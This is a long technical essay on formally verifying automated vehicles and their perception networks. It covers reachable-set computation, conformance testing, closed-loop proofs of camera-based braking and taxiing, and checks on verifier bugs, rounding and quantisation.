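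Even with exact linear equations, the computed set can grow if it is represented by the wrong shape. Suppose the possible states form a square and the motion turns this square by 45° in each step. A tool that stores only upright boxes has to enclose the turned square in a new box, which is √2 times as wide. In the next step it turns that larger box and encloses it again. After eight steps the original square is back where it started, but the box is 16 times as wide and has 256 times the area.

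Engineers call this growth the *wrapping effect*. Shorter time steps make it worse here, because the tool re-encloses the set more often. If each step turns the square by 1°, the box is about 480 times as wide after a full turn. This can happen in a lane-keeping car even when it drives straight, because its offset and heading error affect each other. When the car is left of center, the controller turns it right, which reduces the offset but creates a heading error that the controller then has to remove. On a plot of offset against heading error, a car that swings back and forth across its lane traces a spiral.

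Zonotopes largely avoid the problem because they can turn with the motion. But each step adds new generators for disturbances and remainders, and merging them to save time brings some of the growth back. Althoff and Dolan allow up to 200 generators per state variable, or 1,400 for their seven-variable model, so their program loses little precision from merging.

### Verifying each manoeuvre while driving

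Nobody can verify every traffic situation in advance. The slides *uncover kick off* give a rough count for a road with five lanes and ten surrounding vehicles. If each variable, such as position, speed or lane width, can take only 20 values, there are at least 10^81 situations. *Online verification* therefore checks only the manoeuvre the car is about to perform in its current situation.

The check has to cover possible deviations from the planned path as well as the path itself. As Althoff and Dolan explain in an earlier paper, *Set-Based Computation of Vehicle Behaviors for the Online Verification of Autonomous Vehicles*, a plan may be safe if the car follows it perfectly but unsafe if the car deviates from it. Adding a fixed safety margin around the path doesn't solve this well. The car may deviate by more than a metre in an evasive manoeuvre, but a margin that large would prevent it from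 driving slowly through a narrow gap between parked cars.

In their 2014 paper, Althoff and Dolan compute the reachable set of the car together with its steering and speed controller. They extend every plan with a braking manoeuvre that brings the car to a safe stop. If the space the car might occupy never overlaps the space that other road users might occupy, the car may follow the new plan. Otherwise it continues with the previous plan, which has already passed this check, and brakes to a stop if no new plan passes in time.

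They tried this with the Cadillac on a former steel production site in Pittsburgh. The car made a double lane change at 7.5 m/s around a static obstacle, 13 times on good tarmac and 14 times on a stretch with potholes and loose tarmac. The obstacle and two other vehicles existed only in software. The program proved the manoeuvre safe when an oncoming vehicle was 110 to 120 m away at the start. It could not do so when the vehicle was 85 to 95 m away, so the car had to keep to its earlier plan and stop behind the obstacle.

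The computation took 4.2 s on a laptop for a 7.5 s manoeuvre, making it 1.79 times as fast as the driving itself. This is enough for ordinary planning, but the car travels about 31 m before the result is ready. Althoff and Dolan estimate that an emergency, such as a child stepping into the road, requires a result within about 0.1 s, which is 42 times as fast as this computation. They planned to store verified evasive manoeuvres in a database for emergencies. Heß, Althoff and Sattel similarly compute reachable sets for short standard manoeuvres and connect these into longer ones, because verification during driving is often too slow. In *An online verification framework for motion planning of self-driving vehicles*, Pek, Koschi and Althoff check each planned path as the car drives, using a method designed to fit into existing planning software.

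These tests provide little evidence about perception, because the Cadillac located itself with satellite positioning and motion sensors accurate to about 6 cm, and Althoff and Dolan assume that the car detects every relevant road user. For position and heading, they used the range that contains 99.7% of normally distributed errors, so even the 6 cm isn't a strict limit. Each sensor took 100 readings per second, or 750 during the manoeuvre, and about two of those would fall outside the range. The limits on disturbances, 0.2 rad/s for the rate of change of β and 0.2 rad/s² for the rate of change of the yaw rate, were also provisional. Althoff and Dolan left it to future work to confirm such limits with extensive test drives.

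More recent work uses simpler vehicle models to save time. In *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Yang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) compute reachable sets for other cars in real time and test their planner in simulation and on hardware. They model each other car as a point mass and use the bound on the perception error as the set of its possible starting states. They assume the car will keep accelerating and braking within limits learned from its past behaviour, and the planner widens these limits when the car does something new.

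This makes the sets smaller, but a driver who has never braked hard may still do so, and the program widens the limits only after seeing it. Yang and colleagues note that the method is compatible with a worst-case analysis if the initial limits include the worst case. But their update rule never shrinks the limits, so the learning then brings no benefit.

### Choosing the disturbance from measurements

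A proof for the model applies to the real car only if the model's disturbance is large enough to make the model *reachset-conformant*. This means that, for every starting state and sequence of commands, the model's reachable set at each time step contains every state the real car could reach at that step.

Suppose a model predicts that a car travels 20 m in one second and 40 m in two. In three test drives, it travels 19.7, 20.1 and 20.4 m in one second, and 39.5, 40.3 and 40.6 m in two. If the model's speed is changed to 20.05 ± 0.35 m/s, its reachable sets are [19.7, 20.4] m after one second and [39.4, 40.8] m after two, which contain all six measurements. No smaller uncertainty works, because the one-second measurements alone span 0.7 m.

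Real models have several uncertain quantities, and an algorithm has to choose how much uncertainty to assign to each so that the reachable sets are as small as possible but still contain every measurement. For linear models, this optimization problem is a linear program, as *Guarantees for Real Robotic Systems* (2021) shows. *Reachset-Conformant System Identification* (Lützow and Althoff, 2024) extends the approach to nonlinear models by approximating them along each measured drive.

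They applied it to EDGAR, a full-size automated car, using a kinematic single-track model. From 84 short recordings, the program computed small disturbances for the motion, of up to 0.03 m/s in one direction of travel, 0.02 m/s in the other, and 0.06 m/s² in acceleration. It assigned far more uncertainty to the measurements, up to 2.82 m and 1.84 m for the two position coordinates and 0.79 m/s for the speed.

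The resulting sets contained 98.9% of the measurements in 304 other recordings. To contain all of them, Lützow and Althoff had to triple all the uncertainties, which raises the uncertainties in measured position to about 8.5 m and 5.5 m. They attribute this to outliers in the data, which they suggest removing. But a proof that a car stays in a lane about 3.5 m wide can't allow for position errors of several metres, and removing an outlier is justified only if it was a sensor fault and not a real movement of the car.

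The recordings show only that the small disturbances and the measurement uncertainty are large enough together. If the program has counted some of the car's real movement as sensor noise, sets computed from the disturbances alone to predict the car's true position may leave out places it can reach.

Lützow and Althoff also warn that the tool used for the later proof must be at least as conservative as the one used to choose the disturbance. A more conservative tool produces larger sets, so a smaller disturbance may be enough to cover the data. If engineers then switch to a less conservative tool, the sets shrink and may no longer contain the measurements.

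If a model is reachset-conformant, only some of the properties proved for it also hold for the real car. Suppose the real car, when passing an obstacle, is either on its left at two successive readings or on its right at both. A model in which the car always switches sides between the readings has the same reachable sets, left or right at each reading, so it is reachset-conformant. We could prove that the car in this model always switches sides, but the real car never does. Lützow, Kochenderfer and Althoff (2026), in *Data-Driven Identification of Uncertainty Sets with Conformance Guarantees*, describe a stricter relation, *trace conformance*, which requires the model to reproduce whole sequences of outputs and so also preserves properties that depend on the order of outputs. Reachset conformance is enough to prove that there is no collision, because the proof only has to show that the reachable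 set at each time avoids the obstacle.

### How many tests a conformant model needs

As in conformal prediction, the guarantee is only statistical. If the tests and the next drive are exchangeable, Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that the next drive stays inside the model's sets with an average probability of at least

1 − q / (N + 1)

where N is the number of tests and q is the number of values the program adjusts to fit them. With one adjustable value, this is the same as the conformal bound that uses the largest recorded error.

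Their brake model has six uncertain quantities, and they fitted the uncertainty to six of the eight tests. The model's sets also contained the other two. But even with only one adjustable value per quantity, the formula gives a guarantee of just 1 − 6/7, or 14%. Reaching 99% with six adjustable values would take 599 tests. They acknowledge that a useful guarantee would need many more tests and more varied braking commands, since all eight tests used the same command.

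Engineers can also test parts of the car separately. Lützow, Urbano and colleagues prove that conformant models of the parts form a conformant model of the whole when the parts are connected in series, in parallel or in a feedback loop. A supplier could therefore test the brakes before the rest of the car exists. The number of tests each part needs depends on the total number of adjustable values across all parts, so three parts with six values each need 1,799 tests per part for the same 99%. The combined model's sets are usually larger than those of a model fitted to the whole car.

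New brake pads or a software update can invalidate the model. Until engineers have new measurements, they can enlarge the disturbance by a margin based on experience and repeat the reachability analysis, but the statistical guarantee no longer applies. After enough new tests, they can adjust the disturbance again without changing the equations.

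## Closing the loop between perception and motion

A closed-loop proof combines a bound on the perception network with a vehicle model and repeats the same calculation for every sensor reading. It begins with X₀, the set of possible starting states. For k = 0, 1, 2 and so on, the tool does the following:

1. Find a set Yₖ that contains every estimate the network could give in any state in Xₖ. With a surrogate image model, this means bounding nn(G(x, w)) over all x in Xₖ and all w in W. With an error bound, Yₖ contains g(x) + e for every x in Xₖ and every permitted e.
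2. Find a set Cₖ that contains the command h(y) for every y in Yₖ.
3. Find a set Xₖ₊₁ that contains f(x, u) for every x in Xₖ and every u in Cₖ, under every permitted disturbance. Find another set that covers the motion between the two readings.
4. If either set overlaps the unsafe set, stop and report "unknown". Otherwise, return to the first step with Xₖ₊₁.

If the car's true state lies in Xₖ, its next state lies in Xₖ₊₁, so T rounds without an overlap with the unsafe states prove that the car is safe for T steps. If every state in Xₖ₊₁ is already in one of the earlier sets, the car can never leave those sets, and the proof holds for all time.

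### Braking from 20 m/s

Suppose a car approaches a stationary obstacle at 20 m/s and receives a new distance estimate every 0.1 s, always within 2 m of the true distance. When an estimate is at or below a threshold B, the car brakes until it stops. The brakes take up to 0.3 s to respond and then slow the car at 6 m/s² or more.

In the worst case, one estimate is just above B although the true distance is almost 2 m less. The car then travels 2 m before the next reading triggers the brakes, 6 m before they respond and 20²/(2 × 6) = 33.3 m while they slow it down. The threshold therefore has to be 2 + 2 + 6 + 33.3 = 43.3 m. In general, for speed v, deceleration a, brake delay τ, time between readings Δt and error bound E,

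B = v²/(2a) + v(τ + Δt) + E

The exact result is 43⅓ m, so the threshold must be rounded up, for example to 43.4 m. With 43.3 m, the car could end up 3 cm too far forward.

If the error can be as large as 5 m, the threshold rises by 3 m to 46.3 m. If instead the road is slippery and the deceleration may fall to 4 m/s², it rises to 60 m. Even a drop from 6 to 5.5 m/s² costs 3 m, as much as the larger perception error. In this example, road grip matters more than perception error, but the comparison depends on the speed:

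| Speed | Error 2 m, deceleration 6 m/s² | Error 5 m, deceleration 6 m/s² | Error 2 m, deceleration 4 m/s² |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 m/s | 6.1 m | 9.1 m | 7.1 m |
| 10 m/s | 14.3 m | 17.3 m | 18.5 m |
| 20 m/s | 43.3 m | 46.3 m | 60.0 m |
| 30 m/s | 89.0 m | 92.0 m | 126.5 m |

Below about 8.5 m/s (31 km/h), the extra 3 m of perception error adds more to the required distance than the loss of grip does. The calculation also assumes that the network always detects the obstacle, because no threshold helps if the network can miss it completely.

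### What separate sets forget

The closed-loop algorithm can fail to prove the result just calculated. Suppose the car starts between 59 and 61 m away, the threshold is 43.4 m and the error is again at most 2 m. After nine steps without braking, the car is between 41 and 43 m away, so the estimate lies in [39, 45]. This interval contains the threshold, so C₉ contains both "brake" and "don't brake".

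The third step of the algorithm combines every state in X₉ with every command in C₉, without tracking how the estimate depends on the state. One of these combinations is a car at 41 m that doesn't brake. The real car always brakes there, because the estimate at 41 m is at most 43 m. But the tool still includes the combination, and that car would be at 39 m at the next reading and need up to 39.3 m to stop, so the tool reports "unknown". For this starting set, it would accept only thresholds of 45 m or more.

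With steering, the loss can grow at every step. Suppose a lane-keeping car has an offset p from the lane centre, and its controller changes the offset by −y/2 in each step, where y = p + e and e is at most 0.2 m in either direction. If p lies in [−1, 1], then y lies in [−1.2, 1.2] and the change in [−0.6, 0.6]. Adding the intervals for p and the change gives [−1.6, 1.6] for the next offset. After ten steps, the bound is 69 m on either side. Substituting the formula for y first gives

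p′ = p − (p + e)/2 = p/2 − e/2

This lies in [−0.6, 0.6], and after ten steps the car is within 0.21 m of the lane centre.

### Composition, unrolling and splitting

The substitution is the simplest case of *composition*, which treats the camera model, the network, the controller and the vehicle as one function of the state. Wang, Huang and colleagues (2021), in *Bounding Perception Neural Network Uncertainty for Safe Control of Autonomous Systems*, use it for linear systems. If x′ = Ax + Bu and the controller is u = Ky with y = x + e, then

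x′ = (A + BK)x + BKe

A program multiplies the current set by A + BK and adds the sets for the error term and any disturbance.

Wang and colleagues applied this to a simulated electric motor. They required its speed and current to stay between −0.5 and 0.5 (in the model's units) and started from an estimate of 0.45 for both. With an error of at most 0.05, they proved three of four controllers safe for 15 steps of 20 milliseconds. They could not prove the fourth safe, although all four are stable in the usual control-theory sense.

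They also report that one of the successful controllers is safe for errors up to 0.05 but can't be verified for errors of 0.1 or more. We can conclude little about the controller from the second result, because an estimate of 0.45 with an error of 0.1 allows a true starting value of 0.55, which is already outside the limits.

The paper's error bounds for a perception network come from a separate experiment, in which a small network judges whether a handwritten digit is odd or even. When each pixel could change by 0.01, the bound for the network without a final activation function was on average about a sixth as wide as the network's output range. Wang and colleagues did not connect this network to the motor, citing a lack of suitable examples and the limited efficiency of their approach. Their method assumes that the network makes no error on an unperturbed image.

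Composition takes more work for an image network. *Scalable Surrogate Verification of Image-based Neural Network Control Systems*, by Cai, Fan and Bak, describes two methods. The first adds the vehicle's equations to the network as a final layer, so that a tool such as α,β-CROWN bounds the next state directly. This can fail for nonlinear equations. In a model of a taxiing aircraft, the tool's first rough bound on the steering angle was so wide that the tangent in the equations became infinite. The second method uses exact star sets, which record how each command depends on the state, and passes them to a linear approximation of the vehicle with a bound on the remainder. This method works only for ReLU networks of moderate size.

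Composition preserves the link between state and command within a step. At the end of the step, many tools enclose the result in a box or a few grid cells, which again includes states the car cannot reach. *Unrolling* avoids some of this error by composing several steps into one network. For three steps, that network contains three copies of the camera model, the perception network, the controller and the vehicle, with separate latent variables for each image. The tool encloses the result only once, at the end. It also has to compute the sets after one and two steps, because the car could collide at either point.

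Splitting the starting set reduces both kinds of loss. In the braking example, the tool succeeds with the 43.4 m threshold if it divides the 2 m range of starting distances into 40 pieces of 5 cm. Any piece in which the car may fail to brake then contains only states from which it can still stop. But the number of pieces grows exponentially with the number of state variables, as it does when a tool splits a network's inputs.

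Many closed-loop tools were built for networks that take the vehicle's state as numerical input. The competition that Sasaki and colleagues report on includes two such benchmarks, adaptive cruise control and a small car described by the unicycle model. In both, y = x, so the first step of the algorithm needs no image model. A proof for such a network doesn't cover perception errors unless someone adds them to its inputs. These networks are also small. Cai, Fan and Bak note that those in the 2023 competition generally had a few dozen neurons and at most six layers, and that most of the tools could not handle convolutions.

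### Taxiing with a camera

Cai, Fan and Bak tested composition and unrolling on an aircraft that taxies at 5 m/s and uses a camera image to steer once per second. The camera model is a generator with two latent variables, and its greyscale images are only 8 × 16 pixels. They divided the possible positions and headings into 128 × 128 cells, each about 17 cm by half a degree.

An earlier method, used for comparison, bounds the steering command for each cell, combines that bound with the cell's limits in the equations of motion, and marks every cell that the resulting box touches. Starting from a single cell, it marked 55 cells as reachable after two steps. Composition reduced this to 40, and unrolling both steps reduced it to 25.

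All three methods proved that the aircraft settles near the centre line if it starts anywhere within 10 m of that line and 10° of the right heading. The final set had 661 cells with the earlier method, 383 with composition and 240 with two-step unrolling. However, the improvement from 383 to 240 cells raised the total computing time from 51 to 3,955 hours.

The tighter sets matter when there is little room for error. With cells twice as wide and twice as high, only two-step unrolling proved that the aircraft stays on the runway. With the original cells and a less thoroughly trained controller, composition was enough to prove this, but the earlier method was not.

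### Emergency braking with a camera

Cai, Fan and Bak's second test is closer to the running example. A car approaches a stopped vehicle from up to 60 m away at up to 30 m/s. One network uses a 32 × 32 pixel image to estimate the distance, and a second network turns the estimate and the speed into a braking command. One version of the test uses convolutions and grey images, while the other uses a transformer and colour images. In the transformer version, the generator and controller have a combined 22 convolution layers and two attention layers.

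They divided the distances and speeds into 100 × 100 cells of 0.6 m by 0.3 m/s. For each cell, they first ran simulations to find the smallest range of cells the car could reach. They then asked α,β-CROWN to prove that it never leaves this range, and widened the range by one cell at a time until the proof succeeded. Working backwards from the collision, a second program marked every cell that might lead to one. The remaining cells are proved safe:

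| Network and control rate | Unsafe in simulation | Safe, 1 step | Safe, 2 steps | Safe, 3 steps | Undecided after 3 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, 20 per second | 3,463 | 0 | 384 | 2,669 | 3,868 |
| Convolutional, 10 per second | 3,521 | 390 | 2,892 | 5,739 | 740 |
| Convolutional, 5 per second | 3,617 | 2,859 | 5,883 | 6,035 | 348 |
| Transformer, 10 per second | 3,517 | 390 | 2,890 | 5,707 | 776 |

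At 20 commands per second, one-step analysis could not prove any cell safe, even for a car that is almost stationary 60 m from the obstacle, because the grid enlarges the computed set at every step. At 0.3 m/s, the car moves 1.5 cm in a twentieth of a second, but this takes part of the set into the next cell, and the tool marks all 60 cm of that cell as reachable. After 100 steps, or five seconds, the computed set has crossed the whole 60 m.

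Reducing the control rate gives the car more time to move between enclosures, so the grid loosens the bounds less. The slower controllers are much easier to verify but slightly less safe in simulation, so engineers should be wary of this trade. Smaller cells or a better way to carry sets between steps would tighten the bounds without slowing the controller.

Three-step analysis of all cells took 374 hours of computing time for the convolutional network at ten commands per second and 3,609 hours, or about 22 minutes per cell, for the transformer. These totals are only a rough guide because they come from several machines with different processors.

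The proofs cover little more than one image for each distance. They let each of the generator's four latent variables range from −0.01 to 0.01, but the network's description lists these variables as draws from a standard normal distribution. Four such draws all land within 0.01 of zero about once in 250 million attempts.

### Resolving the undecided cells

Akinwande, Kochenderfer and Barrett (2026), in *Stochastic World Models for Verifying Vision-Based Neural Feedback Systems*, settled all 10,000 cells for the convolutional network at 20 commands per second. Their procedure tries the cheaper methods before the expensive ones:

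- Simulate thousands of drives from each cell and look for a collision. This found 3,464 unsafe cells.
- Propagate bounds forwards from each remaining cell, then optimise the bounds and split the cell if necessary. This proved 2,759 cells safe.
- Unroll several steps, which proved three more.
- Carry the forward set to an intermediate time and show, working backwards from the collision, that no state in it can still reach the obstacle. This proved 3,774 cells safe.

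The whole analysis took 1,043 hours on an H100 graphics processor, and about 1,030 of those hours went to cells that the earlier method had left undecided. Akinwande and colleagues compare the total with 374 hours for the earlier method, but Cai, Fan and Bak give that figure for the slower controller, which issues ten commands per second.

Unrolling helped with only three cells, which is surprising because it was decisive for Cai, Fan and Bak. Akinwande and colleagues have not yet determined why. One likely reason is that they don't round their sets to the grid after every step, so unrolling has less lost precision to recover. They also use it only on cells that forward propagation and splitting could not settle.

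The vehicle model makes many of these cells easy to prove safe. According to Akinwande and colleagues, the modelled car slows by 2.53 m/s² even without braking and by 7.93 m/s² with full braking. At 17 m/s, it stops within about 58 m even if the network never brakes. Applying this calculation to the whole grid gives about 3,780 cells that are safe whatever the network does. The backward analysis settled almost the same number, 3,774, including all 2,669 that Cai, Fan and Bak had proved safe at this control rate.

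At the other extreme, even full braking can't prevent a collision in about 32% of the state space. Simulation found 35% of the cells unsafe, so most of those cells would be unsafe whatever the network did. The network's behaviour determines the outcome in only about 30% of the state space. The new result is still an advance, because around 2,760 of the 6,536 cells it proves safe depend on the network braking in time. But the full count greatly overstates how much of the proof concerns perception.

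### Which variation the image model includes

For the colour version of the benchmark, Akinwande and colleagues replaced the generator with a *world model*, a network that learns to reproduce what a sensor records in each state. Its one latent variable is the height of the sun, from 0° to 90°, so it is clear which conditions a proof covers. They recorded 240 drives in one town of the CARLA simulator and trained the model on images from 150 of them. The model scored 0.82 for structural similarity on new images from that town, where 1 is a perfect match, compared with 0.49 for the earlier generator. It has 29,000 parameters, compared with the generator's 3.9 million.

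With this model, they proved 4,677 cells safe and found 3,498 unsafe in 550 hours. Almost all of the remaining 1,825 cells were still queued for analysis, and they estimated that the full benchmark would take about 3,600 hours.

The analysis lets the sun's height change freely between images taken a twentieth of a second apart. Real sunlight doesn't change this way, so the reachable sets include drives that could not happen. A proof that succeeds despite this also holds when the sun's height stays constant, but some cells may remain undecided only because of these jumps.

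The colour result also uses a convolutional perception network in place of the benchmark's transformer. Akinwande and colleagues compared how many cells they could prove safe in about ten hours with each type:

| Perception network | Parameters | Average distance error | Cells proved safe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional | 98,000 | 0.38 m | 120 |
| Small, with attention | 112,000 | 0.38 m | 55 |
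| Full-size, with attention | 1.73 million | 0.17 m | 10 |

The most accurate network was by far the hardest to verify. At 20 m/s, the 0.21 m difference in average error is small compared with the effect of road grip, so the convolutional network may be the better choice for this task. It might not be in a more complex scene, where a small network could miss objects entirely.

Geng, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Action-Guided Reachability for Deterministic World Models of Vision-Based Systems*, remove latent variables, so their world model produces exactly one image for each state. They argue that latent variables without a physical meaning need wide bounds, which admit many images that a camera would never record. They train the model to reproduce the pixels that most affect the controller and to generate images that result in the same commands as real ones.

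They compared this model with a generator that has two latent variables, on a braking car and three simple control tasks such as balancing a pole on a cart. For the braking car, this model's reachable sets had on average less than a fifth of the area of the generator's, and each took about half as long to compute. However, the comparison favours the model without latent variables, because it doesn't have to cover changes in lighting or appearance. Akinwande and colleagues object that such a model leaves out the variation that makes verification from images difficult. The objection is serious if the car has to drive in changing light, and their sun variable shows that a world model can include at least one such condition.

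The world model also has to match the simulator's camera. For the braking car, drives with the world model differed from drives with the simulator's images by an average of 4.5% of the state range, compared with 5.3% for the generator. The world model's sets were much smaller than the generator's, but it matched the simulated car hardly any better.

### Where the looseness comes from

Geng and colleagues also measured which part of the loop makes the sets too large. They compared the full analysis with one that uses nearly exact command ranges, found by dense sampling, so that only the vehicle equations add looseness. For the braking car, the image model and controller network caused 62% of the excess width when each side of the starting box was 1% of the full range, and 84% when it was 10%. Tightening the vehicle model would therefore help little when the starting set is large.

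A better bound on the networks does help, but at a price. For the same braking car, without splitting, four methods gave these results over a horizon of two seconds:

| Method | Average width of the safety-margin interval | Time per starting box |
|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 1.96 m | 0.13 s |
| Linear bounds, forwards and backwards | 0.62 m | 1.9 s |
| CROWN | 0.23 m | 98 s |
| Approximate star sets | 0.21 m | 149 s |

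Geng and colleagues chose the second method because CROWN takes about 50 times as long and they needed thousands of boxes. How they split an undecided box depends on why it is undecided. Some boxes contain both safe and unsafe starting states, so no bound can settle them without a split. The program predicts the boundary between the two from 1,000 simulated drives and cuts across it. Other boxes are entirely safe or entirely unsafe, but their bounds are too loose to show it. For these, the program tries a cut in each dimension, simulates a drive from the centre of each half and chooses the cut that makes the commands differ most. These predictions only guide the splitting, so a poor one wastes time but can't produce a false proof.

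This works better than always cutting the widest dimension, because some quantities affect the images only later. Brake strength, for example, doesn't show in the current image but changes how near the obstacle appears in the next one. The test covered starting distances of 6 to 8 m, speeds of 6 to 6.4 m/s and a range of brake strengths. The property required the car to avoid a collision and end up at most 3.5 m from the vehicle ahead. Given 800 seconds on an ordinary processor, the new rule left 56% of the starting set undecided, compared with 76% for cutting the widest dimension. Verifying even two seconds of driving from a 2 m range of distances is therefore difficult when brake strength is also uncertain.

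Exact image formulas don't remove the problem either. Estornell and colleagues used their linear bounds on moving scene elements to follow three simulated systems, including the two-armed Acrobot, for several steps. The sets contained all sampled states but became looser with each step, especially for the angle of Acrobot's second arm. Their algorithm bounds the command using the whole image set, then combines that bound with the whole state set. This combination loses the link between command and state. They expect analysing several steps at once, or splitting, to give tighter results. The sets for Acrobot were also looser with 100 × 100 pixel images than with smaller ones, but each image size had its own trained controller, so the number of pixels may not be the cause.

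### Hamilton-Jacobi analysis from simulator samples

*Hamilton-Jacobi analysis* assigns a value V(x) to each state instead of propagating sets. For the braking car, V(x) is the smallest distance to the obstacle that the car will ever reach from x if all disturbances act as badly as possible. The car is safe from every state where V(x) is positive. A program can start with V₀(x) = d, the current distance, and repeat

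Vₖ₊₁(x) = min(d, min Vₖ(x′))

where the inner minimum covers all next states x′ that the disturbances allow. In continuous time, this becomes a partial differential equation.

The calculation requires only the controller's command in each state. A simulator can therefore render one image at each point on a grid of states, and the program runs the network on each image. A grid of 100 distances and 100 speeds requires 10,000 images. The method works with very large networks and detailed scenes because it doesn't require bounding the network or building a surrogate.

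The result is approximate because the program evaluates the network only on images at the grid points. Suppose the grid has points at 30.0 and 30.6 m, and a shadow causes network errors only between 30.1 and 30.5 m. The samples miss the shadow, so the computed values can be positive in states from which the car collides. The next state also usually falls between grid points, so the program estimates its value from the neighbouring points. A finer grid reduces both errors but doesn't prove the result. A proof would require bounds on how much the command and the value can change between neighbouring points, and bounding the command over a small box of states is again a network verification problem.

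One image per state also leaves out changes in weather and traffic. Adding the sun's height as a third dimension with 100 values would increase the number of images to a million. The method is better suited to finding dangerous starting states, which an engineer can then check by running the simulator from each one.

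## Checking a claimed guarantee

The person who has to rely on a proof often receives only the word "holds", a network file and a property file. That answer can be wrong, or it can be right about a network or a set of images that has little to do with the car. The verifier is the first thing to check, because the other checks don't matter if its answer is false.

### Bugs in the verifier

A verification program can be unsound even when the method it implements is sound. In the 2023 competition for verification tools, a tool called Marabou reported every property in a set of vision-transformer tests as proved. No other tool found a counterexample, so nobody could refute these results at first. They later turned out to be unsound because of a problem with an external solver.

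Zhou, Shen and colleagues (2024), in *SoundnessBench*, therefore built networks with counterexamples that they had planted themselves:

1. They took a random input and chose a second point near a corner of the box around it, with every value changed by at least 98% of the permitted ε.
2. They trained a network to misclassify this point by a narrow margin and to classify the rest of the box correctly. During training, they kept attacking the network and retraining it on the results of recent attacks.
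3. They discarded the case if a much stronger attack, with 5,000 steps from each of 1,000 starting points, still found a counterexample.

The last step is needed because most verifiers run an attack before they attempt a proof. If the attack succeeded, the tool would return "violated" without running the code that computes bounds.

This produced 206 false properties in 26 small networks. α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT each "proved" ten of them when splitting neurons, all in networks with average pooling. Both tools relied on the same library, auto_LiRPA, which assumed that pooling windows move by exactly their own width. When they moved by a different amount, the library returned wrong bounds without a warning. Its developers have since fixed this. Agreement between two tools is therefore weak evidence if they share code.

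In a test on problems with planted counterexamples, the 2023 version of Marabou reported 29 false proofs, in networks with tanh or attention. PyRAT reported none, but it didn't find any of the counterexamples either. A tool can pass this test by running out of time, so a pass doesn't show that its proofs are right.

The 2025 competition included a version of this test with 50 properties, all false. Kaulen and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN found a counterexample to every one, although its team had proposed the benchmark. NeuralSAT found counterexamples to 30 and marked 12 of the other 20 as proved, while CORA found none and marked 18 as proved.

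These 30 answers still counted as correct under the competition's strict rule, which accepted a counterexample only if it violated the property without any tolerance when the organisers reran it on their own machine. When they allowed a deviation of one millionth, all 30 counted as wrong, and the two tools' scores on this test fell to −1,500 and −2,700 points. Rounding may explain part of the dispute, but the benchmark was designed so that every property has a counterexample, and according to its description, any claimed proof is therefore likely the result of a bug.

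SAT ReLU, the benchmark that encodes logic puzzles as networks, also has known answers, because its designer generated 50 puzzles with a solution and 50 without one. A tool can therefore err by reporting a solution that doesn't exist or by ruling out one that does. SobolBox, the sampling tool, was penalized for 33 answers, and no other tool gave a wrong answer. However, these networks have a single hidden layer and no pooling, so the test could not have caught the bug in auto_LiRPA.

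Errors were still common a year later. For the main part of the 2026 competition, Ladner and colleagues list 94 wrong results or missing counterexamples for NeuralSAT, 58 for nnenum, and one each for CORA and α,β-CROWN. PyRAT, NNV and Vibecheck had none. Vibecheck is a new tool that its developers call "vibe-coded", which usually means that an AI model wrote most of the code.

Anyone with the network file can test the verifier's bounds by running the network on random images from Z and checking that every neuron's value falls within the bounds computed for it. A tool called ACT already includes this test. If the verifier bounds the distance estimate by [26, 34.5] and one image gives 25.8, the bound is wrong and the proof is invalid, even though the property y ≤ 35 holds for that image.

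A more thorough remedy is for the verifier to write out its proof so that a separate program can check it. For the two-neuron network and the property y ≥ −0.1, the proof would list the cases x₁ ≥ x₂ and x₁ ≤ x₂, each with a formula for y that is never negative. The checker only has to confirm that the two cases cover all inputs and that the arithmetic is right, so it can be much simpler than the verifier. Zhou and colleagues note that existing methods of this kind are specific to a particular verifier. The competition's organisers call such proofs a long-term goal, so most "holds" answers currently come without one.

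### Rounding on the deployed chip

Many verification algorithms assume exact arithmetic, but a chip rounds after each operation, so the result can depend on the order of the operations. In 32-bit floating-point arithmetic, 100,000,000 + 1 rounds back to 100,000,000. Subtracting 100,000,000 then gives 0, but subtracting it before adding the 1 gives 1. In 2025, Kaulen and colleagues found that the same counterexample could violate a property on one machine and satisfy it on another, a problem they had not noticed in earlier competitions.

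The 2026 rules deal with this by requiring the counterexample's input to lie exactly within the permitted set. If the output violates the property only within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool that reported the counterexample gets full points, but the result can't be used to penalise a tool that claimed a proof. Ladner and colleagues concede that this makes borderline cases reproducible but doesn't settle which answer is right on other hardware.

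For a car, the practical remedy is to prove a bound that leaves a margin for rounding error. When a chip adds up n products, the rounding error is at most about n · r times the sum of their absolute values, where r is 2⁻²⁴ for 32-bit numbers. For 1,000 products whose absolute values add up to 100, that is 0.006. With 16-bit numbers, r is 2⁻¹¹ and the limit is 49, which is too large to be useful. Later layers can also amplify the error. If the proof gives y ≤ 34.5 and the total rounding error is at most 0.5, then y ≤ 35 holds on the chip too. A proof of y ≤ 34.9999 with no analysis of rounding should not be trusted to guarantee y ≤ 35 on any hardware.

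### The network in the car

Engineers often convert a trained network to 8-bit numbers to make it faster, which is called *quantisation*. If the weights lie between −1 and 1, neighbouring 8-bit values are about 0.0078 apart, so each weight can change by up to 0.0039. For a neuron with 1,000 inputs between 0 and 1, the weighted sum can then change by up to 3.9. Most of these changes cancel out in practice, but a proof has to allow for the worst case, so a result proved for the original network doesn't apply to the quantised one.

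One solution is to verify the quantised network directly, and another is to bound the difference between the two networks' outputs. The competition's new file format allows a property to involve several networks, so users can now specify that the two estimates differ by at most 0.3 m on every image in Z. Proving this, together with y ≤ 34.5 for the original network, would give y ≤ 34.8 for the quantised one.

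Researchers sometimes also change a network so that verification tools can handle it. Kaulen and colleagues describe vision transformers that use a different normalisation layer from the usual one, and a database system in which one large network replaces a tree of small ones. Such changes are reasonable in a benchmark, but a safety argument can use the resulting proof only for the altered network.

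A guarantee also depends on the code around the network. Many systems subtract an average brightness from each pixel and divide by a standard deviation before passing the image to the network. If pixel values run from 0 to 1 and the standard deviation is 0.25, a proof for ε = 0.01 on the normalized values covers a change of only 0.0025 in the camera image, which is less than one grey level. On the output side, a proof about a detector's candidate boxes does not cover which box non-maximum suppression keeps.

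Running the verified file and the car's complete software on the same recorded images can reveal a mismatch between them. If their outputs differ by more than the margin in the proof, the proof doesn't cover the car's software. Agreement on a sample of images is encouraging, but it doesn't bound the difference on other images.

A guarantee has to be checked again after every software update. Zhao and colleagues rate formal methods as the least work to repeat after a change, because often only a small part of the proof needs updating. That may be true of a proof about braking distances, but retraining a network usually changes all its weights, so the verifier has to start over.

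### The range of conditions

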